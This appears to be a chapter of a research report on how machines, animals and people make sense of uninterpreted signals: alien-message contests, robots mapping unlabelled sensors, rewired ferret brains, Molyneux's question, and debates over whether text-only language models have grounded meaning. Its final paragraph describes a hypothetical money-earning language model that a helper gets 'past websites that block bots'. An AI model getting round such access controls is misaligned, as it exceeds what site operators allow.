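Yudkowsky's story also assumes that clever people could make sense of bits from a stranger, and volunteers have tested this assumption. In late June 2022, a member of an online forum set a contest called Alien Message. Participants received one binary file and had two weeks to find the process that produced it. After two days, one of them posted a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

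The file contained 2,095 numbers. The first three are 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and the program generates the rest by working along the list, taking two neighbours, x and y, at a time. If either is above 2 or below −2, it adds x/2 to the end of the list and moves along one place. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves along two places. The next five numbers are therefore 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. Participants noticed that many numbers stood next to their own negatives, and the winner saw that some were exactly half of an earlier number.

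The participants had a large head start because the file used the standard format in which ordinary computers store decimals, which one of them recognised early. The opening numbers also look tidy only in base ten, because 1.3 has no exact binary form. The setter counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but regretted his choice of format. He also thought the task was too easy because the file contained every number the process generated. A camera records a few effects of a much larger system.

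A sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, asked for another program of about the same length. This one used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The setter expected nobody to solve it, and nobody had posted a solution there by May 2024. One reader suspected that the first contest had used up people's interest, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence about what determined solvers could do. Still, a Solomonoff learner would give two programs of similar length a similar prior probability. People found the first program quickly because each number depended in a simple way on two earlier ones, so they could work out the rule a piece at a time.

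Messages designed to be read are easier to interpret. The astrophysicist René Heller published a pretend radio message of 1,902,341 bits. Its length is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which suggests seven pictures of 359 by 757 pixels. *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes the responses. One solver wrote in the discussion thread *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge* that the solution took only a few hours, and mentioned having had a lot of practice with binary numbers.

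A Sign in Space, an art project by Daniela de Paulis, was much harder. In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message to Earth, and three observatories recorded it. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the radio data. Decoding it took another year. On 7 June 2024, Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli sent de Paulis their solution, a picture of five amino acids drawn as clusters of dots. Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone* credits them with correctly interpreting the information in the message's header, but says the message's meaning is still open. They could recognise the amino acids because human chemists have an agreed way of drawing molecules, and a reader who had never seen such a diagram would have seen only five groups of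 dots.

The contest closest to the webcam case was Eavesdropping on Aliens. Its creator doubted that anyone could decode an arbitrary file, and had been arguing with a programmer who thought that inferring physics from one frame was barely beyond human ability. The programmer predicted that the shortest programs for reproducing a camera's data would contain a model of the scene and a list of corrections. The creator hid a camera image in a file of more than a megabyte. Each pixel was stored as four groups of seven bits. In each group, six bits carried data and the seventh was a parity bit, a check that keeps the number of ones even. The pixels followed the Bayer pattern used in most digital cameras, in which each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter.

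People saw the picture before they had worked out this packaging, the reverse of what the setter expected. They got a rough but recognisable picture by laying out the data with the wrong number of bits per group and skipping most of it. This worked because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. One solver then worked out the parity bits, the colour filter and even the formula for the artificial noise the setter had added.

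A reasoner who had never heard of parity could still find a parity rule that holds in group after group, or a colour pattern that repeats every two pixels. Knowing about human technology, in this case digital cameras, helped the solver choose which regularities to try first. That matters a great deal when there are many layers. If a file has ten layers of encoding, each with 1,000 possible forms, 10,000 attempts are enough as long as a correct guess at each layer produces a visible improvement. If only the complete solution is recognisable, there are 10³⁰ combinations. For this reason, a commenter on the sequel to Alien Message advised future setters to leave a recognisable clue in every layer. Natural sensors often leave such clues, but they are not guaranteed to.

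The programmer's prediction failed. The solver's best version of the file took about 712,000 bytes, hardly fewer than a good general-purpose compression program needed once the packaging was removed. Roughly 465,000 of those bytes were the added noise. The rest described patterns of brightness, without any model of a solid object under a light. The solver thought such a model might start to save space with dozens or hundreds of pictures of the object from different angles, but not with one. A better reasoner might do more with a single picture, and a cleaner picture might have helped. A participant identified the picture by searching the web for matching images. It was a stock photograph of a piece of bismuth, a metal that forms rainbow-coloured crystals.

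## How do machines and brains work out what their sensors report?

The people who decoded the hidden photograph could guess that its pixels came from an ordinary camera. A robot with unlabelled wires or a newborn animal can't make that guess, but it keeps receiving new readings and can usually move and see what changes. Roboticists have been building programs that use this since the 1990s.

### A robot with 29 unlabelled sensors

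Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, connected a learning program to a simulated robot in a 6-by-4-metre room. At every step the program received 29 numbers and sent back two. At the start it had no information about what any of them meant, except that nothing changes while both outputs are zero. Twenty-four of the numbers it received came from a ring of distance sensors, one of which was broken and always read 0.2. Another came from a battery gauge, and the other four came from a compass. The two outputs set the speeds of the robot's right and left treads.

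The program first wandered, picking a new random pair of outputs every second, and collected 3,000 sets of readings in five minutes. It then compared each pair of sensors in two ways, by the average difference between their readings at the same moment and by how often each gave high, middling or low readings overall. It counted two sensors as similar if, on both measures, the gap between them was less than twice the gap between either one and its closest match.

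Sensors on opposite sides of the ring face different walls, so their readings have little in common. But each sensor resembled its neighbours (sensor 0, for example, resembled sensors 1, 2, 22 and 23). By following these resemblances from one sensor to the next, including across the gap left by the broken sensor, the program put all 23 working distance sensors into one group and left the other six numbers on their own.

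The program then turned the differences into a map. If sensors A and B differ by 1, B and C by 1, and A and C by 2, all three fit on a line. If every pair differs by 1, they form a triangle, which needs a flat surface. Fitting 23 sensors exactly can take up to 22 dimensions, but the first two accounted for most of the variation, so the program kept only those. The sensors formed a ring with a gap where the broken one belonged. Pierce and Kuipers also tried the method on a small camera that slid over a photograph of the Oregon coast, and the program recovered the square grid of the camera's 25 light sensors.

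With a map, the program could detect movement, for example when a nearby wall showed up first in one sensor and then in the next. This let it learn what its motors did. It tried 32 combinations of tread speeds, each many times and in different places, and averaged the movement that each produced. Then it looked for a few basic movements from which it could build all the others. It found two: turning on the spot, and driving forwards or backwards.

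Differences between sensors can't distinguish a map from its mirror image, so the program might have mapped the ring in reverse. That would not have hurt its driving, because a mirrored map also mirrors every movement the program measures, so each command still produces the readings it predicts. Like the learner in the fifty-fifty climate, the program can predict just as well with "left" and "right" swapped.

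Pierce and Kuipers acknowledge how much they supplied. Their learning methods contain a good deal of statistics and control theory, and assume that neighbouring sensors give similar readings, that the effects of the motors are roughly proportional to the commands, that nothing else in the room moves, and that the robot stops immediately when its outputs go to zero. The simulated sensors had no noise. Real sonar often violates the first assumption because sound glances off smooth walls, and a real robot would need a built-in reflex to avoid damaging itself while it wandered. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the 1997 program as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

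### Scrambled pictures

Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary photographs in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007). They treated the pixels of every image as if they had been shuffled in the same unknown way. Their method measures how similarly each pair of pixels behaves across many images, links each pixel to the ones most like it, and lays the resulting network out flat. About a thousand images were enough to recover the rough positions of about a thousand pixels. An ideal learner would need far less data, since the unknown order adds only about one raw frame's worth of prediction loss, but this method can run on an ordinary computer.

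The method relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, which depends as much on the world as on the camera. If the camera filmed only television static, no pixel would resemble any other and the method would fail.

Movement can fill that gap. In *Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière (2016) simulated an eye with 84 by 84 pixels, divided into 49 patches. He shuffled the pixels within each patch and changed each pixel's brightness scale separately, sometimes reversing light and dark. The eye then made a million random jumps over pictures of white squares on a black background. For each kind of jump and each pair of patches, the program measured how well the content of one patch before the jump predicted the content of the other afterwards. The prediction is unusually good when the jump moves whatever was in the first patch into the second.

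Laflaquière found the same pattern when the eye explored pure noise, and it was cleaner because noise has no regularities of its own. A speck in one patch doesn't help predict what is in the next patch, but after the right jump the same speck appears there. The program could also use what it had learned to bring a feature to the centre of the eye. Given the readings the feature would produce there, it could look for the feature in the surrounding patches and choose the right jump. However, Laflaquière told the program which pixels belonged to which patch, and all eight of its possible jumps were exactly one patch wide.

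Modern image networks learn the layout of a picture as a by-product of some other task. The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts a picture into square patches and attaches a list of numbers to each one to mark its position. These lists start out random, so at first the network has no information about which patches are neighbours. After the network has been trained to name the contents of photographs, patches that are close together have similar lists, and the lists clearly reflect the picture's rows and columns. In one test, removing these lists lowered accuracy only from about 64% to 61%.

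The vision transformer's designers had still built in some information about which pixels are neighbours by cutting each picture into patches. In *An Image Is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), Duy-Kien Nguyen and colleagues dropped that step and fed a transformer single pixels, each with position numbers that started out random. It performed well on small images. Applying the same shuffle to the pixels of every image makes no difference to such a network, because it has to learn every position anyway. The network still needs a task to learn from, which people had supplied for the vision transformer by labelling photographs.

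In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), Yujin Tang and David Ha designed an agent to cope with having its inputs shuffled while it worked. They gave each input its own copy of the same small network, which receives only that input and the agent's last action. The networks' outputs are combined in a weighted sum, which is the same whatever order the inputs arrive in. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart using five inputs, including the cart's position and the speed at which the pole was falling. When they shuffled the five inputs in the middle of a run, the agent soon recovered.

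A position and a speed respond differently to a push on the cart, so each small network can identify from a short stretch of readings which one it is receiving. But it can do this only because the agent has already trained on the same pole for many rounds, with a score after each. By the time the inputs are shuffled, each one can only be one of five things the agent has been trained on. That is a much easier problem than the one Pierce and Kuipers set, and probably more common in nature, since animals inherit a lot of information about the kinds of signal they will receive.

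### Cancelling a change

The programs described so far worked out how their sensors are arranged. A harder question is whether an agent could discover that there is a space outside it, and how many dimensions that space has. In 1895, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that our idea of space comes from the changes that we can cancel by moving. If a cup moves a metre away from you, it looks smaller, but you can step forward and make it look as it did before. If the cup turns from red to blue, you can't undo the change by moving.

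Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this into a calculation. The agent first holds its surroundings still, makes many small random movements and counts how many independent ways its readings can change. Call this number m. It then keeps its body still while the surroundings change, and gets a second count, e. Finally, both change at once, which gives b. Changes that either side could have produced are in both of the first two counts but appear only once in the third, so the number of independent changes that the agent can cancel is:

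d = m + e − b

In the first row of the table, an eye with many light cells can slide along a rail, and the scene it looks at can slide along a parallel rail. Sliding the eye one way has the same effect as sliding the scene the other way, so each count is 1 and d is 1. In the next two rows, the eye has a lid and the scene can change in a second way. The last two rows come from published simulations.

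| The agent can | Its surroundings can | m | e | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slide | slide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| slide and lower its eyelid | slide and change colour | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| slide and lower its eyelid | slide and grow dimmer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| turn its head and both eyes | move three lights over a sphere | 9 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| move its head and eyes, and open and close its eyes | move nine lights in any direction | 14 | 27 | 35 | 6 |

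The last row describes a virtual rat's head from a follow-up paper, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues' *Perception of the structure of the physical world*. The rat had 80 light cells, two ears and eight whiskers. A random formula mixed their signals into 300 inputs, and another turned 300 outputs into movements of the head and eyes. From these numbers alone, the program arrived at six, the correct number of independent ways a solid object can move in ordinary space (three directions and three rotations). The program also found output commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids in different directions.

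This works without a description of the sensors because cancelling a change restores exactly the same readings, and identical readings stay identical under any encoding. The unknown encoding that caused problems for the learners in earlier sections therefore does not affect the calculation, provided it loses no information and varies smoothly.

The third row of the table shows a weakness in the count, which does not distinguish changes in brightness from changes in position. A lowered eyelid can make up for a brighter scene, just as a step forward can make up for a cup that has moved away. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a set of notes on a program that reproduces the 2003 method, gives the eyelid case as an example of a change that the body can cancel. The problem did not arise for the virtual rat because its lights never changed in brightness.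 If the lights could all have dimmed together, the rat's pupils could have cancelled the change, and the count would have been 14 + 28 − 35 = 7.

The simplest way of counting is also hard to use in practice, because it treats the effects of movement as straight lines, which is accurate only for very small movements. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, tested it on the two-eyed head in the fourth row. It worked well when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, which is too small to be useful for a robot, and became steadily less reliable as the movements grew. A standard method for curved data did worse at first. It never got m or b right and got e right only about 40% of the time, apparently because the readings varied far more in some directions than in others. To address this, the team let the agent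 adjust its own movements until the readings spread out more evenly.

Someone also has to keep the surroundings still during the first count. An agent on its own would have to notice when its surroundings moved, which means discovering that it has surroundings. *Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a very simple agent, a distance sensor that one motor turns from side to side in front of a wall. While the wall stays still, each motor position always gives the same reading, and the agent has no evidence that anything exists besides itself. When the wall moves, a different pattern of readings replaces the old one. The program sorted its experience into 15 such patterns, one for each position of the wall, and could treat a switch between them as a change it had not caused. This worked only because the wall moved less often than the agent did.

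### Is it really space?

The space such an agent finds depends on what its body can do. Terekhov and O'Regan (2013), in *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, simulated an agent whose retina slides inside a tray. The agent can't see where the retina is, but it gets a signal from its muscles. Suppose one view appears when the muscle signal reads 3 and another when it reads 4. After the scene shifts, the first view appears at 5 and the second at 6.5. The agent keeps a list of these pairs, 3 with 5, 4 with 6.5 and so on. The list is the same for any scene that shifts by the same amount, whatever the scene contains. The agent can therefore recognise "the same movement" in a circle of lights and in a star, even though it has no ruler and its muscle signal is distorted.

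Because this agent's retina could slide but not rotate, it could never cancel a rotation of the scene. It would therefore class an object's position as spatial, but it would group the object's orientation with colour and shape. Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent that lives among sounds and can shift the pitch at which it listens. It builds the same kind of lists, so it ends up with a "space" made of pitch.

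From this they argue that physical space may not exist, and that our impression of it could be a simplification that brains invent. Their simulations don't support so strong a claim, because the regularities the first agent discovered came from a space the programmers had built into the simulation. The agent that listens is better evidence for a weaker conclusion, that an agent can learn the structure of the changes it can cancel without learning whether they are changes of place or of pitch. This is close to Newman's objection to Russell.

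Movement can also give a single glimpse some meaning. In *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features*, Laflaquière (2018) simulated an eye with 25 light cells, each with its own unknown response to brightness. A plain grey wall therefore produces 25 different numbers that look like noise. But these numbers stay the same wherever the eye moves on the wall, while those from a straight edge stay the same only when the eye moves along the edge. The program tried 1,000 small random movements on each of 2,000 patterns of light and shade, and used the results to work out how uniform each pattern was and which way it ran. It returned the eye to its starting point after every movement, so it didn't need to check whether the eye was still looking at the same thing.

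Learning to identify objects takes far more data. In *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018) hid two small patterns in a grid of random pixels. The patterns looked just like their background, but they kept their internal arrangement when they moved, while the background occasionally changed at random. An agent that saw only nine pixels at a time sorted what it saw into three sets, one for each pattern and one for the background, using data gathered over 30 million steps. An eye making three movements a second would take almost four months to make that many without a break.

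### Robots that learn their own bodies

A robot that knows how its camera works can devote all its learning to its body. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) reviews several decades of attempts, many of which begin with random movements like a baby's. One program, by Alexander Stoytchev, recorded where markers on a robot's body appeared in its camera for each joint setting. It grouped markers that moved together into body parts, and could later extend this model to include a tool in the robot's hand.

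Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues took this much further in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (*Nature*, 2025). They filmed a robot for two to three hours as it carried out random commands, and trained a network to predict how every visible point on its body would move in response to a small change in each command. If one more unit of air in tube 2 moves a fingertip 4 mm left, and one more unit in tube 5 moves it 1 mm up, then two more units in tube 2 and three more in tube 5 will move it 8 mm left and 3 mm up. The network worked for both a soft hand driven by air pressure and a rigid hand with 16 motors. Soft robots are very hard to describe in equations, and many have no sensors in their joints. Once the network had learned a robot's body, a single ordinary camera was enough to control it.

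In this case the body was unknown but the sensor was known, since Li's team supplied the positions of the training cameras, the geometry that connects a three-dimensional scene to a picture of it, and software that could already follow points from one frame to the next. Pierce and Kuipers's program found its own sensor layout, but in a far simpler world. Both methods assume that small commands have proportional effects, and Li's network must also be trained again for each robot. *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, by Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson (2025), uses a short video from one camera to build a model that lets a robot notice changes to its body, such as damage, and adjust its movements.

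Other recent systems need no new training when the body changes. Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal trained one network, LocoFormer (2025), to walk or roll in many different randomly generated simulated robots. It can then control a real robot it has never used, without an exact description of the robot's limbs, and it adapts when a motor fails. It does this by keeping a long record of its recent commands and their results, including falls. Like Tang and Ha's agent, it infers which of many possible bodies it has. The designers supplied the range of possible bodies and a score for walking well.

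Networks that accept new sensors usually depend on a simpler kind of help. Panopticon, which Leonard Waldmann and colleagues presented in 2025, can interpret images from satellites whose cameras were not in its training data, but it must be given the wavelength of light that each channel records. This information is part of a sensor model, and a person gets it from the manufacturer's data sheet.

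### Rewired ferrets and rotated eyes

Brains have no data sheet describing their sensors, but parts of them can take on a sense they do not normally handle. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported the best-known demonstration in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). They damaged one side of the brain in newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the relay that normally carries signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. They left the other side intact.

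Once the ferrets were grown, the team trained them to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, the lights reached only the normal side of the brain. When the team then showed lights to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the light spout. They should have gone to the sound spout if auditory cortex turned every signal into something like a sound. After the team destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets no longer responded to lights shown to that side as lights.

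The rewired auditory cortex had evidently organised itself around the signals it received. Related work from Sur's laboratory found that its cells responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, although they were less neatly arranged. The ferrets also saw less fine detail with the rewired cortex than with normal visual cortex.

But the retina had already processed the image before it reached the cortex, and fibres from neighbouring parts of the retina still arrived next to each other, so the image kept its spatial layout. The rewired side could also draw on a normal hemisphere that had learned how to respond to lights. The experiment shows that auditory cortex doesn't have to contain a sensor model for hearing, but not that a brain can interpret signals in any arrangement.

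An older experiment shows what can happen when the sensor model is built into the wiring. In the 1940s, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut frogs' optic nerves and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back, but each fibre returned to its original target in the brain. When a fly appeared above one of these frogs, the frog struck downwards, and it never learned to correct this. The frogs were like the learner that was certain its sensor was normal. People are more flexible. In the 1890s, the American psychologist George Stratton spent eight days wearing lenses that turned his view upside down, and by the end he could get about fairly well.

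Fibres like the frogs' find their places using chemical markers. These vary in strength from one side of the retina to the other and from top to bottom, so each fibre has something like a pair of map coordinates, and the target area has matching markers. This takes very little genetic information. Even a full list of the order of the million or so fibres in the human optic nerve would take up only about 0.3% of what the human genome could hold, and a few smoothly varying markers make such a list unnecessary.

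Activity then sharpens the map. Before a ferret's or a kitten's eyes open, waves of electrical activity sweep across its retinas, so neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time. The brain can use that timing to work out which cells are neighbours, as Pierce and Kuipers's program did for sensors with similar readings. Evolution has in effect provided both a rough map and test signals for correcting it.

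### Molyneux's question

In 1688, the Irish writer William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought he couldn't. In this report's terms, the question is whether people are born with a bridge between touch and vision.

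Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011). Their subjects were five people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth because of clouded lenses or corneas. Within two days of surgery on one eye, each examined a shape made of toy building blocks and then picked it out from a pair.

| First examined by | Then chose by | Average score |
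|---|---|---|
| touch | touch | 98% |
| sight | sight | 92% |
| touch | sight | 58% |

Touching the shapes was not enough for the subjects to recognise them by sight. Their score of 58% was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The first two rows rule out the simplest other explanations, that the subjects had misunderstood the task or saw too poorly to tell the shapes apart.

The team retested some of the patients and found that they had improved greatly, in one case after only five days. They had received no special training, only everyday experience of seeing. Five days is a short time to learn a connection between two senses from nothing, which suggests that the brain was ready to make it once both senses were responding to the same objects.

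The philosopher John Schwenkler has questioned whether the test was fair. A newly sighted person might match two pictures of a shape by comparing patches and outlines without yet seeing either one as a solid object. The difficulty would then lie in seeing the shapes rather than in comparing sight with touch. Schwenkler suggested letting patients move around the objects, or using raised flat shapes.

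Other animals may be born better able than people to link touch with sight. Elisabetta Versace and colleagues tested newly hatched chicks in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (2024). The chicks spent their first day in darkness with either smooth or bumpy objects. When they saw both kinds for the first time, those that had lived with smooth objects approached the smooth ones more than the other chicks did. They had no chance beforehand to learn how touch and sight go together. However, the experiment tested texture, not shape, and the chicks had to tell apart only two kinds of object.

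### Newborn chicks and networks with the same view

Chicks are useful for this research because they can walk within hours of hatching, and researchers can control everything they see. In 2013, Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, he showed them that object from new angles next to an unfamiliar one. The chicks treated the first object as a companion and tended to stay near it, and they recognised it from most of the new angles.

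Image networks usually train on millions of pictures, but a chick sees many too. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood moved a virtual camera through a copy of the chamber to collect the views a chick would have had. They trained vision transformers on tens of thousands of these images without labels, using a rule that views close together in time should get similar descriptions. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. So this skill doesn't seem to need much innate knowledge of objects beyond a tendency to connect things seen one after another. Chicks appear to rely on the same tendency. Wood's group found that chicks raised with jerkily moving objects were poor at recognising them from new angles.

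The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled views to read out the networks' answers, whereas a chick shows its answer by walking up to a screen. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines*, by Manju Garimella and colleagues (2024), removed this advantage. The team put several kinds of learning program into artificial chicks that moved around a virtual chamber and faced the same choices as live chicks. Both kinds of chick grew up with one object in front of one background. All the real chicks could later recognise the object in front of new backgrounds, but none of the artificial ones could, because they had learned the object and its background as a single picture.

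Separating an object from its background is therefore a good candidate for an ability that evolution supplied, though these results can't show how. Evolution could have supplied a built-in way of grouping things that move together, or a better learning rule than the programs had. It has certainly given chicks some knowledge of what to look for. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed in 2005 that chicks with no visual experience preferred to approach a few dots of light moving like a walking hen rather than the same number moving at random. Dots moving like a walking cat attracted them just as much.

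## What can a system trained only on text know about the physical world?

The newly hatched chicks had touched an object before they first saw one. A language model trained only on text has neither seen nor touched anything. Its inputs are codes for words and parts of words. It can still explain how to boil an egg or why wet roads are slippery, but people disagree about how much it knows when it does.

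People who disagree about what a text-only system can know often have different kinds of knowledge in mind. One kind is structure, meaning how things relate to one another. A system has learned some structure if it has learned that lemons are yellow, sour and smaller than melons. A second kind is reference, which is whether the system's word "lemon" refers to real lemons. A third is knowing what a lemon tastes like, which philosophers call the felt quality of the experience. A system could have the structure without the felt quality, and perhaps without the reference.

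Developers now train leading models on images as well as text, and often on sound, so text-only training is used mostly in research. It lets researchers separate what language provides from what the other inputs add.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the reader never learns what any of them means. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting some symbols to the world through sensing and movement, and building the rest from those. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can pick out a zebra at first sight after reading that it is a striped horse.

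Only a few words may need to be learned through the senses. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues found that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others. But in Harnad's view, a text-only system has no sensory grounding for even that 1%.

The best-known version of the problem is a thought experiment that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict what the second islander will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in her place. It handles small talk well, and when the first islander describes a catapult she has built to throw coconuts,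 praise is a good enough reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus can't help her because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

The octopus fails partly because it has too little data. It has read only the messages of two people who never discussed fighting bears. Bender and Koller put the islander's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense. Current models give sensible advice because many people have written about bears and sticks. The story is therefore poor evidence about what a text-trained system can say.

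Bender and Koller also argue that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", a claim that better answers would not refute. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and text contains only the words.

In *Language writ large*, Harnad has since suggested that constraints within human language may explain some of the coherence of language models when there is enough text. He still holds that the models completely lack sensorimotor grounding.

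### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) gives a careful reply to the critics. He reduces their case that language models do not think to two premises: language models lack senses, and thought requires senses. He argues against both.

Against the second premise, Chalmers describes a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not feel one another. Avicenna thought this man would still be sure that he existed. The floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers prefers the example of an AI system with no inputs at all. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove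 that there are infinitely many primes.

This description contains no obvious contradiction. Chalmers argues that we should treat whatever we can coherently conceive of as possible unless we find a specific reason not to. He looks for such a reason in several theories that tie the mind to the senses, the environment or the body. Each has a weak version, in which some thoughts depend on these things, and a strong version, in which all thoughts do. Only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers, but the evidence supports the weak ones. The concept of red plausibly includes a memory of seeing red, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two includes anything similar.

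A critic could reply that thinking might have a hidden nature that includes sensing, much as water turned out to be H₂O. A machine without senses that seemed to think would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that thought works this way, and says a machine that could schmink would be on a par with one that could think.

Chalmers's argument depends on treating conceivability as a guide to possibility, which many philosophers reject. It also doesn't explain how a pure thinker would acquire its concepts, and Chalmers accepts that a human with no working senses from birth would very probably never learn to think. The argument blocks the inference from "it has no senses" to "it cannot think", which Chalmers says was his only aim. It gives no reason to believe that any actual system thinks.

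He also concedes that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or point to an object in view and think "that one". In slides for a debate at New York University, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he gives two examples of what a system without senses could not fully understand, redness and how to ride a bike. A pure thinker could hypothesise that three quantities obey a certain law, but could not know them as heat, weight or colour. Its knowledge of the outside world would be almost entirely structural, which leaves it open to Newman's objection to Russell.

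Chalmers compares a pure thinker to Mary, a character the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary knows all the physics and biology of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. But Chalmers doubts that seeing red would let an ideal reasoner in her position answer any new questions. If he is right, a text-only system might not know what red looks like at all and still make no mistakes about red things.

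### Other people as sensors

The first premise, that language models have no senses, depends on what counts as a sense. If any channel that brings in information from outside is a sense, then text is one. The text a language model learns from comes from people who looked, listened, measured and wrote down what they found, so those people serve as its sensors.

Chalmers uses this connection to explain how a model's words could refer to things. People wrote "Obama" because of a particular man, and their writing caused the model to produce the word, so a chain of causes runs from the man to the model's output. Human speakers often rely on such chains too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell the two apart.

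Bender and Koller would answer that Putnam could at least recognise a tree. The two sides disagree about whether a speaker must be able to find the thing it is talking about. Chalmers thinks the community's use of the word is enough. Bender and Koller object that a text-only system "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world", and that the community's having this ability doesn't give it to the system.

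The words "left" and "right" illustrate what such a system is missing. Suppose there is an exact mirror image of our world. Hearts there are on what we would call the right, but people there call that side "left". Their libraries would contain the same sentences as ours, so a system could not learn from reading which of the two worlds its text came from. On Chalmers's view, the system's word "left" still refers to the correct side in either world, because it inherits its reference from the people who wrote the text. But if somebody gave the system a camera and no further instruction, it would not know which half of the picture to call "left". This is the same problem as in the fifty-fifty climate, with books in place of thermometer readings.

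Few words are as symmetrical as "left" and "right", so text can determine a great deal of structure. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) imagines a system that reads a huge number of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from one station to another and how many stops it takes. With enough answers, the system could work out the whole network without knowing what a train looks like. Pierce and Kuipers's robot worked out the layout of its sensors in a similar way, from the differences between their readings.

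Studying people born blind is one way to test how much language can convey about a missing sense. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott reviews the evidence in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. Blind people's judgments of which colours are alike often resemble those of sighted people, though they vary more. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted people agreed about which kinds of object tend to come in one colour. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match, but not two books. They agreed less about what colour things were. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black, and explained that black fur would absorb heat in the cold.

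A system trained only on text relies on people as its sensors, and people seldom write down what every reader can see. Most sheep are white, but English speakers use the phrase "black sheep" far more often than "white sheep". A learner that took the frequency of words for the frequency of things would therefore have a wrong sensor model, and would have to correct it from other text, such as an article about breeds of sheep. Blind people can fill gaps in what they are told with touch, hearing and a lifetime of moving about, which a language model can't do. Their example shows that a person can learn about colour without vision, but not that a system can do so without any senses.

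### Is grounding enough without a body?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between Harnad and Chalmers. They compare five standard definitions of intelligence and conclude that any agent that has motivation, can predict, understands causes, and can learn from experience would satisfy all five. They then ask what each of these four properties requires.

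In their view, prediction requires no grounding because language models already predict text very well from its statistics. Motivation does require grounding, because an agent that only manipulates symbols has no reason to prefer one state to another. Learning from experience requires it for the same reason, and understanding causes requires an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does. That environment can be digital. A chess program, for example, needs no body because its environment is a board with fixed rules and a score at the end.

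Their main example is a language model that works on the internet with tools, files and a goal, such as earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes, compare what each kind of work earns, and do more of what pays. A cooperative person transfers money for it and gets it past websites that block bots, but the model has to come up with all the ideas.

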